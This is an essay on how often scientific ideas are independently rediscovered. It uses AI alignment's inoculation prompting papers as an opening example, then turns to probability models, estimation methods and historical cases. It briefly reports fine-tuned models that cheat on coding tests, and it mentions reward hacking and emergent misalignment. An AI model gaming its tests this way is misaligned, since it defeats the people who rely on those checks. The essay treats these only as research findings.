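# Independent rediscovery of AI alignment ideas and what its frequency shows

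## What independent rediscovery is and why its frequency might matter

Independent rediscovery happens when two or more people reach the same idea without knowing of each other's work. A recent example comes from AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. When developers fine-tune a language model, training it further on chosen examples, it often learns an unwanted behaviour along with a useful skill. In October 2025 two groups published the same remedy. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on code that did no more than pass the given test cases, and added a request for such code to every training prompt. When they later left the request out, these models cheated less than models trained on the same code without the request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers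 in capitalised Spanish, with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of each example. The model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Both groups think that the request reduces the pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour in general. According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, they learned of each other's work too late to merge the projects, so they agreed on one name and released their papers together.

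Sociologists of science use the term "multiple" for a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. A singleton has only one known finder. In a simultaneous discovery, the finders work at about the same time, before either could read the other, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection. In a delayed rediscovery, the later finder could have read the earlier work but did not know of it. The textbook case is Gregor Mendel's work on heredity. He presented his results on peas in 1865 to almost no response, and in 1900 three botanists (De Vries, Correns and Tschermak) each announced much the same thing. Their work was a delayed rediscovery of Mendel's results and also a simultaneous discovery among the three of them.

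A singleton, a discovery with only one known finder, might have been made independently by others if it had been published later. Once a finding is widely known, nobody has reason to make it again. A researcher who sees a rival's paper halfway through a project may drop the project, leaving no record of a second finder.

Independence also comes in degrees. Wichers and colleagues mention a third concurrent study of inoculation prompting, by Azarbal and colleagues, which applied the idea to reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example). But Azarbal also co-wrote the Wichers paper, so a count of three independent finders would include Azarbal twice. A count of multiple discoveries means little unless we also know how separate the finders were, how alike two findings must be to count as the same, and how many people were looking.

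### Alignment and the people who work on it

A coding model that cheats to pass its tests has done what its training rewarded, not what the programmers wanted. Alignment researchers study that gap. They ask how to give a machine the goal its makers intend, how to tell whether it has adopted that goal, and how to keep control of it if it hasn't.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety side of the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the chance that machines far more capable than people would end human life. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by machine learning researchers, then turned this worry into a technical agenda of five problems. They included reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising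 systems whose work people cannot fully check. Many of the field's priorities came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good.

Much of this work took place outside journals. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) reports that alignment researchers put a substantial portion of their output on the Alignment Forum, a curated website, as well as in preprints and conference papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collects AI safety papers from organisations including the nonprofits Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research, the university-based Center for Human-Compatible AI, the government's UK AI Security Institute, and companies such as Anthropic and Meta.

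*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than the leading academic institutions in safety and reliability research from 2020 to March 2025. But citations measure attention rather than originality, and a much-cited company paper may develop an idea that a university group had first.

People in other fields worked on parts of the alignment problem long before, under other names. Economists study how an employer can get good work out of someone who has other interests and knows more about the job. Control theorists, whose engineering work underlies thermostats and autopilots, study how to steer a system towards a target, and sometimes how to infer a system's target from its behaviour. Philosophers have argued for far longer about what it is to want something and whose wants should count. Someone working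 on alignment may therefore rediscover an idea from a literature they never thought to check, where it has a name that a keyword search would miss.

### Where the study of multiples began

"Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 article by the American sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas, lists some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person made independently, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Ogburn and Thomas wanted to know how much history owes to exceptional people. Leibniz's work suggests that mathematicians would have had the calculus even if Newton had died in childhood. On this view, the distribution of talent in a population changes slowly while knowledge and tools accumulate, and once a society has both the boat and the steam engine, someone is very likely to combine them. Lists of this kind have serious flaws,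 and many of the entries involve disputes over who did what.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton made a much stronger version of the claim. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he proposed that multiples are the normal case and that singletons are the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's thought, quotes his phrase from that article that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". The essay also retells one of his examples. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unknown when he died, and other people made them again, which should not happen if a discovery depended on the peculiar gifts of one mind.

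The claim is hard to refute when put so broadly, because a defender can always say that others would have made a discovery if its one finder had not made it first. Merton (1963) was more careful two years later, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Even then, the inevitability holds "only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Merton still allowed for genius. He thought that other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a good many people to do so.

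Merton pointed out that many people had noticed multiples before him. A footnote lists Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein, Nikolai Bukharin and the mid-nineteenth-century leader writers of the London *Times*, among others, and Merton found the main ingredients of the idea in Francis Bacon, some 350 years before Merton's own work. The footnote only lists names and does not establish that each person reached the idea without having read any of the others. Merton was struck that people kept noticing multiples and drawing the same moral, but hardly anyone studied them systematically.

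More recently, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the claim on citation data and supported Merton's view. Its examples also show that "independent" can be a loose term. It treats Franklin and Gosling's 1953 account of the DNA double helix as independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson and Crick had worked with data from Franklin's laboratory.

### Five explanations for a high rate

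If independent rediscovery turns out to be unusually common in alignment, people will draw quite different conclusions from it, depending on what they think causes it.

The most flattering explanation for independent rediscovery is natural framing, meaning that some ways of stating a problem come from the problem's structure, so people with different backgrounds arrive at them whether or not they talk to each other. The demand to see inside opaque models may be an example. Roytburg and Miller find it both in AI safety, where it is called interpretability, and in AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as bias, where it is called transparency.

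A less flattering explanation is poor communication. People repeat a discovery because the first announcement never reached them. Merton compares that announcement to a signal that gets lost in the noise of a very large information system and has to be sent again. Safety and ethics are again an example. Across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same camp, though this measures only co-authorship, and researchers also read people they never write with. There are similar complaints about other divides. Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, describe limited contact between researchers who test what a model does and researchers who examine its internal workings. A forum post, *Alignment Gaps*, describes mismatched agendas and terminology among academic, industrial and independent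 researchers.

Rediscovery may also be common because the search space, the set of ideas people can reach with the knowledge and tools they have, is so small that anyone who looks for long will find most of it. For instance, a fine-tuning run has a limited number of parts that researchers can change. Tan and colleagues contrast their change to the prompt with the main alternatives: more data, a different training objective, or intervention on the model's internals.

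A small search space and a natural framing are easy to confuse, since both lead people to the same idea. Two strangers who have to meet in a large city without having agreed where may both go to the main railway station because it stands out among thousands of possible places. In a village with one café, they meet there because there is nowhere else. Someone who knows only that they met cannot tell whether they had many places to choose from or just one.

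The finders may be less separate than they look, because a shared text, teacher, tool or training may have given them both the idea. An earlier paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general, reported that training on insecure code did not have this effect when the prompt asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. That result may have given both inoculation groups the idea. Their announcement lists it as closely related work, and Tan and colleagues present their technique as an explanation of it. The shared source can also be a whole culture. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, which describes close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk of intellectual monoculture in the AI safety community.

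The number of people searching also affects how often an idea is rediscovered. If each researcher has a one per cent chance of finding an idea in a given year, a group of twenty will go without a finder in about four years out of five. In a group of a thousand, about ten people will find it in the same year, even though the idea is no more natural than before. The forum post *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?* offers this explanation for the present, comparing researchers to hungry gatherers who all head for the nearest fruit. The explanation is hard to test because the record usually includes only the people who succeeded. Merton acknowledged that, in the historical cases, nobody knows how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

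Several of the five explanations can apply to the same case, and they answer somewhat different questions. Poor communication explains why nothing stopped the second finder from repeating the work, but not why both finders reached the same answer. Explaining the shared answer requires a natural framing, a shortage of alternatives, a common source, or so many people trying that some were bound to coincide.

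The right response to a high rate of rediscovery depends on its cause. If economists and machine learning researchers state a problem the same way because its structure led both groups there, their agreement is some evidence that they have stated it well, though much weaker evidence if both took the statement from the same book. If there are few ideas to find, more researchers working on the same question will mostly find what others have found. If the cause is poor communication, the remedy is better literature search. Eugene Garfield, who built the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, recalls in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* (2004) that one of its stated goals was to prevent or identify unwitting duplication.

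Merton thought that funders worried too much about duplication. Funding a second team on a routine problem may well be a waste of money. But on a hard problem, several teams raise the chance that anybody solves it, and a finding made two or three times is more likely to get attention than one made only once. A funder who pays for only one team per problem to avoid duplication may end up with no solution at all.

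## What probability models say about repeated discovery

The Victorian statistician Francis Galton argued in *English Men of Science* that people "ignorant of each other's labours" had made the same great discoveries, such as photography and the origin of species, too often for luck to explain. He inferred that they must have drawn on "a common but hidden source". In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price calculated how much simultaneous discovery luck alone could produce.

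Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each grab an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. The apples stand for possible discoveries and the men for scientists. The chance that one man misses a particular apple is 0.999, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. On average, about 368 apples are grabbed by nobody, 368 by one man, and 264 by two or more. More than a quarter of the apples are therefore multiples, even though no apple is riper than the rest and nobody told the men where to reach.

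With many apples and many pickers, the result depends only on the average number of pickers per apple, usually written μ. The proportion of apples with exactly *k* hands on them is then e^−μ μ^k / k!. This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare, independent events such as misprints on a page. Setting *k* to zero gives the untouched apples, e^−μ, and setting it to one gives the singletons, μe^−μ. Historians know nothing of the untouched apples, so they can only ask what share of the *found* ideas are multiples:

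(1 − e^−μ − μe^−μ) / (1 − e^−μ)

| Average finders per idea (μ) | No finder | One finder | Two or more | Multiples as a share of found ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

When μ, the average number of finders per idea, is 1, about 42 per cent of known discoveries have more than one finder. More than a third of the ideas still have none, and only luck separates them from the others. A historian who saw only the known discoveries might therefore wrongly conclude that discoveries are bound to happen. For an idea to have a 99 per cent chance of being found, μ has to be about 4.6, and then only about one known discovery in twenty would have a single finder. Finding every one of 1,000 ideas would take about 7,500 random picks on average.

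Merton thought that singletons, discoveries made by only one person, needed a special explanation. In a Poisson model with an average of one discoverer per idea (μ = 1), they outnumber multiples by chance alone. A forum post, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, takes almost the opposite view from Merton and recommends singletons as models for researchers who want to make a difference, on the grounds that nobody else was close to finding them. Some singletons are surely like that. Others are ideas that three people would have found on average, but that only one happened to find.

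When μ is small, the share of found ideas that are multiples is roughly μ/2, so doubling the number of searchers roughly doubles that share. The *number* of multiples nearly quadruples, because about twice as many ideas are found and each is about twice as likely to be found again. Among 1,000 ideas, going from μ = 0.1 to μ = 0.2 raises the expected number of multiples from about 5 to about 18. A research field that doubles in size could therefore produce many more multiples without any change in its ideas or in how well its members communicate.

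Merton wanted a way to calculate how much duplication is worth having before another team would add little to the chance of a solution. The calculation is simple in Price's orchard model, but it requires μ, the average number of finders per idea, which is hard to know for a real problem. Increasing μ from one to two raises the proportion of ideas found from 63 to 86 per cent, while increasing it from three to four raises the proportion only from 95 to 98 per cent. When 95 per cent of ideas are found, more than four in five of those are multiples.

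### Fitting the model to historical lists

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own publications, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes several tests of the model on historical data. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the number of finders per multiple, both in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. The following year he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance with two other explanations, genius and the zeitgeist (an intellectual climate that makes a discovery ripe). Chance explained the data best, followed by the zeitgeist.

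Merton's 1961 article counted 264 multiple discoveries, which happens to be the total that Price's tree model produces. Of these, 179 had two finders, 51 had three, 17 had four, and 17 had five or more. Price's model would give 184, 61, 15 and 4. The agreement is close for discoveries with two, three or four finders and poor for those with five or more, an early sign of the long tail that Li and colleagues later found in Merton's data and three other collections.

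But a list of multiples omits the singletons, and nobody can list the ideas that were never found, which Simonton calls "nulltons". The fit has to estimate both from the relative numbers of discoveries with two, three or more finders. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of three-finder to two-finder discoveries is μ/3. Merton's counts give a μ of about 0.85, which implies that about 37 per cent of all discoveries made should be multiples. Simonton elsewhere tabulated 12,761 major scientific contributions between 800 BC and 1900. If the same proportion held there, more than 4,500 of them would be multiples, over three times the 1,434 in the largest collection that Li and colleagues could find.

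Simonton concluded that historians have missed a great many multiples, especially those with few finders. That is plausible, since a discovery with two finders is recorded as a singleton if one of them is forgotten. But most discoveries may instead have a much lower μ, and the people who compiled the lists may have noticed the famous ones, which many scientists had been pursuing. We can't tell which explanation is right from a good fit to a list that contains only multiples.

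In 1983, the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a different model, in which people stop looking once they hear of a discovery, so each find makes another less likely. This "negative contagion" would spread finders more evenly over ideas than Price's model of blindfolded pickers does, and the variance in the number of finders would fall below the mean. (In a Poisson distribution the two are equal.) Simonton replied that the mean and variance in the historical lists are almost the same, with the variance slightly higher both in his own data and in the two older lists. He added that both models give a probability of over one third that an idea never has a finder, which is a difficulty for the view that multiples prove inevitability.

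Simonton then ran six Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a random process many times on a computer and count the results. All six started from the same chance mechanism. He added, in turn, exhaustion (a supply runs out with use), communication of successes and of failures, and differences in how likely each attempt is to succeed. The models gave the same distribution of multiples by number of finders but different numbers of nulltons.

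A small change to the orchard model shows how this can happen. Suppose that news of a find takes a year to spread, that everybody then stops looking for that idea, and that the search continues until every idea has been found. An idea becomes a multiple only if somebody else finds it during that year. If an average of 0.57 further finders arrive in that year, this model reproduces the ratio of three-finder to two-finder discoveries in Merton's list exactly as well as the simple Poisson model does. The two models also give nearly the same number of four-finder discoveries, about 10 and 11 respectively. But the simple Poisson model leaves about 43 per cent of ideas undiscovered, while the model with delayed news leaves none.

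Communicating failures could increase the number of nulltons, the ideas that nobody finds. If people hear that a clever colleague tried an approach and got nowhere, they may abandon an idea that the next person to try would have found. Adding 1,000 apples that nobody can reach to the model also increases nulltons, from 368 to 1,368, but leaves every multiple and singleton unchanged. A list of multiples, however long, therefore can't show how many unreachable ideas there are.

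### When some ideas attract more attention

Price's model treats all the apples in the orchard as equally easy to reach, which is its least realistic assumption. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a rare case in which researchers could measure how unevenly teams were spread across problems. Biologists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape normally submit it to a shared databank before they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used those submissions to see how many teams worked on each group of similar proteins. The most popular group drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Proteins with features that predicted more citations attracted more teams.

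If 900 of 1,000 ideas are obscure, with an average of 0.05 finders each, and 100 are popular, with an average of 3, then about 44 of the obscure ideas get a finder and only one of those becomes a multiple. Of the popular ideas, 95 get a finder and 80 become multiples. In total, about 139 ideas are found, and 81 of them (58 per cent) are multiples.

The overall average here is 0.345 finders per idea. If the same searchers spread out evenly, they would find about 292 ideas, and 47 of those (16 per cent) would be multiples. Crowding the searchers together more than triples the rate of multiples and more than halves the number of ideas found.

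Anyone who saw a rediscovery rate of 58 per cent and assumed equal attention would greatly underestimate how many ideas are left to find. In Price's orchard, that rate requires a μ of about 1.56, at which searchers find nearly four fifths of all ideas. The 139 ideas found would therefore seem to come from a total of about 176, leaving 37 to find, when the true number left is 861.

Singletons are also a mixture. About 15 of the roughly 58 in this example are popular ideas, which average three finders each but here happened to get only one. Somebody else would very probably have found these ideas, which make up roughly a quarter of the singletons.

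Unequal attention also complicates the dispute between Simonton and the sociologists. Both unequal attention and positive contagion, where one find makes another more likely, push the variance in the number of finders per discovery above the mean. A long tail of discoveries with many finders could therefore come from people influencing one another or from people independently preferring the same few problems.

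Clancy calculates that an idea with a 2 to 3 per cent chance of being published each year has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of remaining unpublished after twenty years. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. Clancy thinks science has plenty of backup discoverers for ideas that look important in advance, but few for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but that chance may rise as related knowledge accumulates or fall as a field loses interest.

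Communication can make repeated discovery less likely, by telling people what has already been found, or more likely, by directing their attention to the same problems. Clancy reports evidence from the First World War, drawn from work by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. After 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with each year of the war. This suggests that preventing repetition was not the main effect of communication, since scientists who lost contact would then have continued to work on the same problems and unknowingly duplicated each other's discoveries.

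The result counts against the idea that poor communication alone produces many multiples, although titles show topics rather than discoveries, and governments at war may have wanted different research. Two groups that stop reading each other's work may drift towards different problems, which leaves fewer chances for them to make the same discovery. Poor communication should produce the most repetition where something else, such as a common education or an urgent practical need, keeps both groups working on the same problems.

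### Estimating how many ideas remain

Ecologists face a similar difficulty when estimating how many fish live in a lake. In a method called capture–recapture, they catch some fish, tag them, put them back and count how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one group of researchers lists 40 ideas for solving a problem, a separate group lists 30, and 12 ideas appear on both lists. The first group found 12 of the second group's 30 ideas, or 40 per cent. If it found the same proportion of all the ideas there are, the total is 100. The general formula for the total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 12. The two groups have 58 different ideas between them, so about 42 remain to be found.

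The estimate depends heavily on how strictly the judge decides that two ideas are the same. It doubles to 200 if a strict judge accepts only 6 of the 12 matches, and falls to 60 if a more lenient judge finds 20.

The method also assumes that the groups searched independently. Suppose that both began by copying the same 10 ideas from a textbook. Then only 2 of the 12 matches are coincidences, between 30 ideas that the first group thought of and 20 that the second did. Those figures imply 300 ideas outside the textbook and 310 in all, whereas the same lists implied a total of 100 when all 12 matches were treated as independent. The new estimate is very rough because it rests on only 2 matches. A shared source can therefore make the search space look smaller than it is. Researchers who deliberately avoid one another's topics will have few matches, which makes the space look larger than it is.

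Other methods need only one pool of proposals and a count of how often each idea occurs in it. Imagine a contest that draws 60 proposals containing 26 different ideas. Twelve ideas occur once, eight occur twice, and the other six occur 10, 8, 5, 3, 3 and 3 times.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next proposal will contain a new idea by dividing the number of ideas that occur only once by the total number of proposals. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it essentially to Alan Turing. Of the 60 proposals, 12 contain an idea that occurs in no other. Each of those 12 would have looked new to somebody who had read only the other 59, so the next proposal should have about a 20 per cent chance of being new.

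The unseen share is the share of future proposals that would be new, which may be very different from the share of ideas that nobody has found. In the lopsided example of 1,000 ideas, 86 per cent have not been found, but nearly all of those are obscure, so the next find has only about a 17 per cent chance of being new. Good–Turing estimates that chance correctly despite the unequal attention. Somebody who mistook the 17 per cent for the share of ideas left would wrongly conclude that most had been found.

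The Chao1 formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the number of missing ideas from the number that occur once, *f*₁, and the number that occur twice, *f*₂. In Price's orchard with *N* apples, *f*₁ is on average *N*μe^−μ and *f*₂ is *N*μ²e^−μ/2. Dividing the square of *f*₁ by twice *f*₂ cancels every μ outside the exponent and leaves *N*e^−μ, the average number of untouched apples. In the contest this gives 12² / (2 × 8) = 9 missing ideas, for a total of 35. If some ideas are more popular than others, the true number missing is higher, so statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound.

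The estimated total can be far too low. In the lopsided example, there are 1,000 ideas, but Chao1 gives a total of about 210. Splitting the searchers into two equal teams and applying capture–recapture to their lists gives 164. Both estimates are low because the methods mostly count the popular ideas.

A related measure is the collision probability, the chance that two proposals drawn at random belong to the same idea family. Proposals in a family rest on the same central move and fail or succeed for the same reason. If we treat each of the 26 ideas in the contest as a family, 100 of the 1,770 possible pairs of proposals match, so the collision probability is 5.6 per cent. Eighteen equally popular families would give about the same figure as the contest's 26 families of unequal size. If one family attracts half of all proposals and fifty others attract 1 per cent each, the collision probability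 is about 25 per cent, the same as with four equally popular families. A high figure therefore shows that proposals are concentrated, but not whether searchers have few options or keep choosing the same one.

Real contests, including ones on alignment problems, can supply the counts that these methods need. But they tend to give every entrant the same background reading, so entrants may reach the same idea because they read the same material. One remedy is to compare groups that prepared from different material. If ideas overlap much less between groups than within them, the reading probably explains part of the agreement.

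### What each explanation predicts

A high rate of multiples is compatible with all five explanations for rediscovery, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as when the finders worked, where they came from, what they cited and what happened when more people joined the field. Mathematics has useful cases because mathematicians can usually agree on whether two theorems are the same.

The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers, are a strong candidate for a natural framing. Takakazu Seki's account came out in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, both posthumously. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, cites historians who examined the possible contacts between the two mathematical cultures and judged the discoveries independent. Methods for modelling chance have a similar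 history. *Re-inventing Willis* lists repeated discoveries of the branching process, a model of how a population grows or dies out when each member leaves a random number of successors. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s. Galton, who thought chance could not explain simultaneous discovery, and Henry Watson rediscovered it in the 1870s while studying the extinction of surnames. Others later reached it from genetics, polymer chemistry and nuclear physics. The problem has the same structure in all these fields, though the long run of rediscoveries also suggests that researchers in each field read very little of the others' work.

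People with very different backgrounds can make the same discovery because there are few possible discoveries to make. In 1619, Kepler classified the semiregular tilings, which cover a flat surface with two or more kinds of regular polygon in the same arrangement at every corner. Whitty lists three later rediscoveries, by Paul Robin in 1887, the mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and the entomologist Andreini in 1907. Only eight such tilings exist, so no one could find a ninth, whatever their background. In contrast, people who share a natural framing can still come up with other ideas.

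In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about permutation groups, the mathematics of rearrangement. Most of it was already in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870. Whitty passes on a suggestion from the mathematician Peter Cameron that the theorem had little use until mathematicians were close to classifying the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Jordan's readers may have seen the result and had no reason to remember it, in which case poor communication doesn't fully explain the rediscovery and better indexing would not have helped much.

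Shared sources are easiest to spot when the finders cite them. Whitty calls such sources "unlocking ideas". Around 2003, three independent proofs settled the same question about Moufang loops, a type of algebraic structure, and all three relied on a classification that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987. Bernhard Riemann set out a plan in 1859 for proving the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, and two mathematicians independently proved it in 1896. A search limited to the months before each discovery would miss these sources, which appeared 16 and 37 years earlier. A missing citation is also weak evidence that there was no shared source, since people forget where they met an idea.

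The graph theorist Frank Harary thought independent discovery was "probably more the rule than the exception" in a field growing as fast as his own. Whitty attributes this to new fields attracting clever people who each uncover some of the basic truths. The searchers who matter are those who can attempt a given problem, and they may be far fewer than the field's members. If a proof needs difficult, specialised methods, repeated discovery can be rare even in a crowded field. In 1998 Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, proved a well-known conjecture about colouring graphs with a long, difficult, computer-assisted argument built on methods that only a small and well-coordinated group used. Whitty considers the chance of a simultaneous proof very remote.

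Several of these patterns can occur together. The two inoculation prompting groups worked at the same time in a busy field, which is consistent with many people searching, but both may also have drawn on the earlier result on insecure code. A group that reached the same remedy without knowing that result would be better evidence that the framing is natural than a third group that had read it.

| Explanation | Timing | Range of backgrounds | Mutual citation | Effect of adding searchers |
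|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural framing | Any time after people meet the problem; gaps can last centuries | Wide | Finders need not cite each other or any common text | Many newcomers reach the same idea, but others still turn up |
| Poor communication | The later finder starts after the earlier work is available | Separate fields, languages or places of publication | The later finder does not cite the earlier one | More repeats of published work, provided the groups keep studying the same problems |
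| Small search space | Repeats build up as the options run out | Wide or narrow | No particular pattern | New ideas dry up, whatever the newcomers' backgrounds |
| Shared source | After the source appears, sometimes decades after | Mostly people who know the source | Finders often cite the source but not each other | People who know the source add repeats; people who don't add different ideas |
| Many searchers | Close together, and more often as the field grows | Whatever the field contains | Finders cite the same recent work, and each other once they learn of the coincidence | While finders are scarce, doubling the searchers nearly quadruples the number of multiples |

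## When two discoveries are the same, and what their agreement can show

To count multiples, we first have to decide which discoveries are the same. Historians have argued about this for decades in the case of the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form, as when a brake turns motion into heat, but the total never changes. In 1959 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn presented it as a simultaneous discovery and named twelve people who had independently worked out "essential parts" of it, most of them in the 1830s and 1840s.

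*Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019) describes how Kuhn graded the twelve. Only four combined a general statement with numerical applications: the German physician Julius Robert Mayer, the English experimenter James Joule, the Danish engineer Ludvig Colding and the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Four others, including the French engineer Sadi Carnot, dealt only with the exchange of heat and work. The remaining four, including Michael Faraday, had no quantitative concept of energy. Kuhn called all twelve "pioneers" rather than discoverers. Whitty quotes him as admitting that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" but a disorderly emergence of its parts.

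The historian Yehuda Elkana objected in 1970 that the supposed co-discoverers of energy conservation had worked on different problems and found different things. A group of English natural philosophers studied how efficiently one kind of power converts into another, and showed that heat is a kind of motion. A mostly German group asked where animals get their heat and whether nature conserves anything, and those questions led to Helmholtz's mathematical statement of the conservation principle.

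The details give Elkana a good deal of support. According to Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, Carnot's published theory held that heat passes through a steam engine without being used up, much as water passes over a mill wheel. Joule held that the engine turns heat into work. Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, quotes an 1856 lecture in which Colding said that thinking draws on the forces of nature. Colding concluded that those forces must be declining, because intellectual life was growing and the overall sum was fixed. A modern physicist would call that a denial of energy conservation.

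Merton's side can reasonably reply that no two discoveries match in every detail, so a strict enough standard would rule out multiples by definition. Merton wanted to know whether science would have gained the same knowledge without a particular person. Joule started from the running costs of electric motors and Mayer from physiology, but that difference matters little to Merton's question, provided that either would have given later physicists what they needed.

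The scientists' behaviour also supports Merton, since people rarely fight over priority unless they think a rival has found what they found. Colding attacked Mayer in 1856 for giving a worse account of the same relationship between forces, and Helmholtz had told an audience in 1854 that the two men had the same law. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone who wants a share of a famous discovery has a reason to redescribe their early work in its terms.

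### Who decides that two discoveries match

The sociologist Augustine Brannigan, whose contagion model Simonton had disputed, thought that a finding becomes a discovery when a scientific community later recognizes it as one. In *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*, Lynch and Coulter list the four conditions he thought people apply: the finding must be possible, the result of motivated research, true, and unprecedented. Whether a finding is unprecedented depends on what other people have done, not on what happened in the laboratory that produced it. Two laboratories can therefore follow the same procedure and get the same result, and colleagues will call one a discovery and the other a replication.

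Brannigan applied this to Mendel, the standard example of delayed rediscovery. He argued that Mendel had been studying what happens when breeders cross varieties, a topic his contemporaries knew well. In Brannigan's account, Mendel became the founder of genetics only in 1900, when a priority dispute between De Vries and Correns made it useful to credit someone who preceded both.

Brannigan's argument explains well how Mendel got the credit, but it doesn't show that the match was invented, since Mendel's paper and De Vries's both contain the same three-to-one ratio. The argument does complicate counting, because a match enters the record only when somebody who knows both pieces of work declares it. Fields whose researchers care about their history will therefore appear to have more multiples.

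The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test: whether the idea was part of a work's central message. Patinkin (1982) applied it to John Maynard Keynes in *Anticipations of the General Theory?*. Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936 explained mass unemployment by a lack of total spending. Admirers of the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and of a group of economists in Stockholm credited them with reaching this theory before Keynes. Patinkin replied that Kalecki and the Stockholm group had mostly worked on other problems, and that what they wrote about similar problems was not central to their work.

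The test guards against the common mistake of reading a modern idea into a sentence from an old book. But it also excludes a lot. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* describes German economists who anticipated Keynesian theories and applied them before 1936, then rejected parts of Keynes's book when it came out. Patinkin's test excludes them because their central message differed from his.

The better standard depends on what the count is for. A count meant to show whether a framing comes easily to people should include the Germans, and even passing remarks, since a person who mentions an idea in passing has still had it. Patinkin's test is better for judging whether economics would have had Keynes's theory without Keynes, because an author who doesn't see the importance of an idea is unlikely to develop it.

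### How a vaguer description raises the rate

The number of people on Kuhn's list who count as discoverers of energy conservation depends heavily on how the discovery is described. All twelve found "an essential part of the concept of energy". Four of them found a general principle with numerical applications, or three if the historian Kenneth Caneva is right that Colding had no concept of energy. Helmholtz may be the only one who found a mathematical law for the whole of physics.

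Price's orchard shows roughly how large the effect can be. With an average of half a finder per idea, 23 per cent of found ideas are multiples. If a historian adopts a vaguer description that counts every four ideas as one, the average rises to two finders per idea and the share of multiples to 69 per cent, even though the discoveries themselves are unchanged.

Likewise, merging families can raise the collision probability but never lower it. If two families attract shares *a* and *b* of all proposals, merging them replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)², which is larger by 2*ab*. Merging two families that each attract 10 per cent of proposals therefore adds two percentage points.

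The more narrowly ideas are described, the lower the rate of rediscovery, and with narrow enough descriptions no two people have ever had the same idea. Mathematicians can avoid this problem better than most because they can prove that two statements are equivalent. Whitty points out that Kazimierz Kuratowski stated a theorem about curves while two Americans, Orrin Frink and Paul Smith, stated it about graphs (networks of points and lines), and nobody doubts that it is one theorem. Mathematicians still have to judge some cases. Anton Kotzig proved only a restricted version of a well-known theorem about the greatest flow a network can carry. Thomas Clausen shares the credit for an 1840 theorem on the Bernoulli numbers based on a ten-line notice, and it is unclear whether he had a proof.

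Anyone counting rediscoveries needs to decide what makes two ideas the same before starting, because choosing the standard after seeing which ideas look alike can produce almost any rate. For people who want to solve a problem, the most useful standard is probably whether two proposals belong to the same idea family. For example, a water wheel that pumps its own water back uphill looks nothing like a motor that charges its own battery, but they belong to the same family because both need to get more work out than goes in, and both fail for that reason.

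### Checking that the finders were independent

Two people discovered an idea independently if neither got it from the other, directly or through a third person, and they didn't both get it from another source. Historians can almost never prove this, but they can check the places where a connection should have left a trace.

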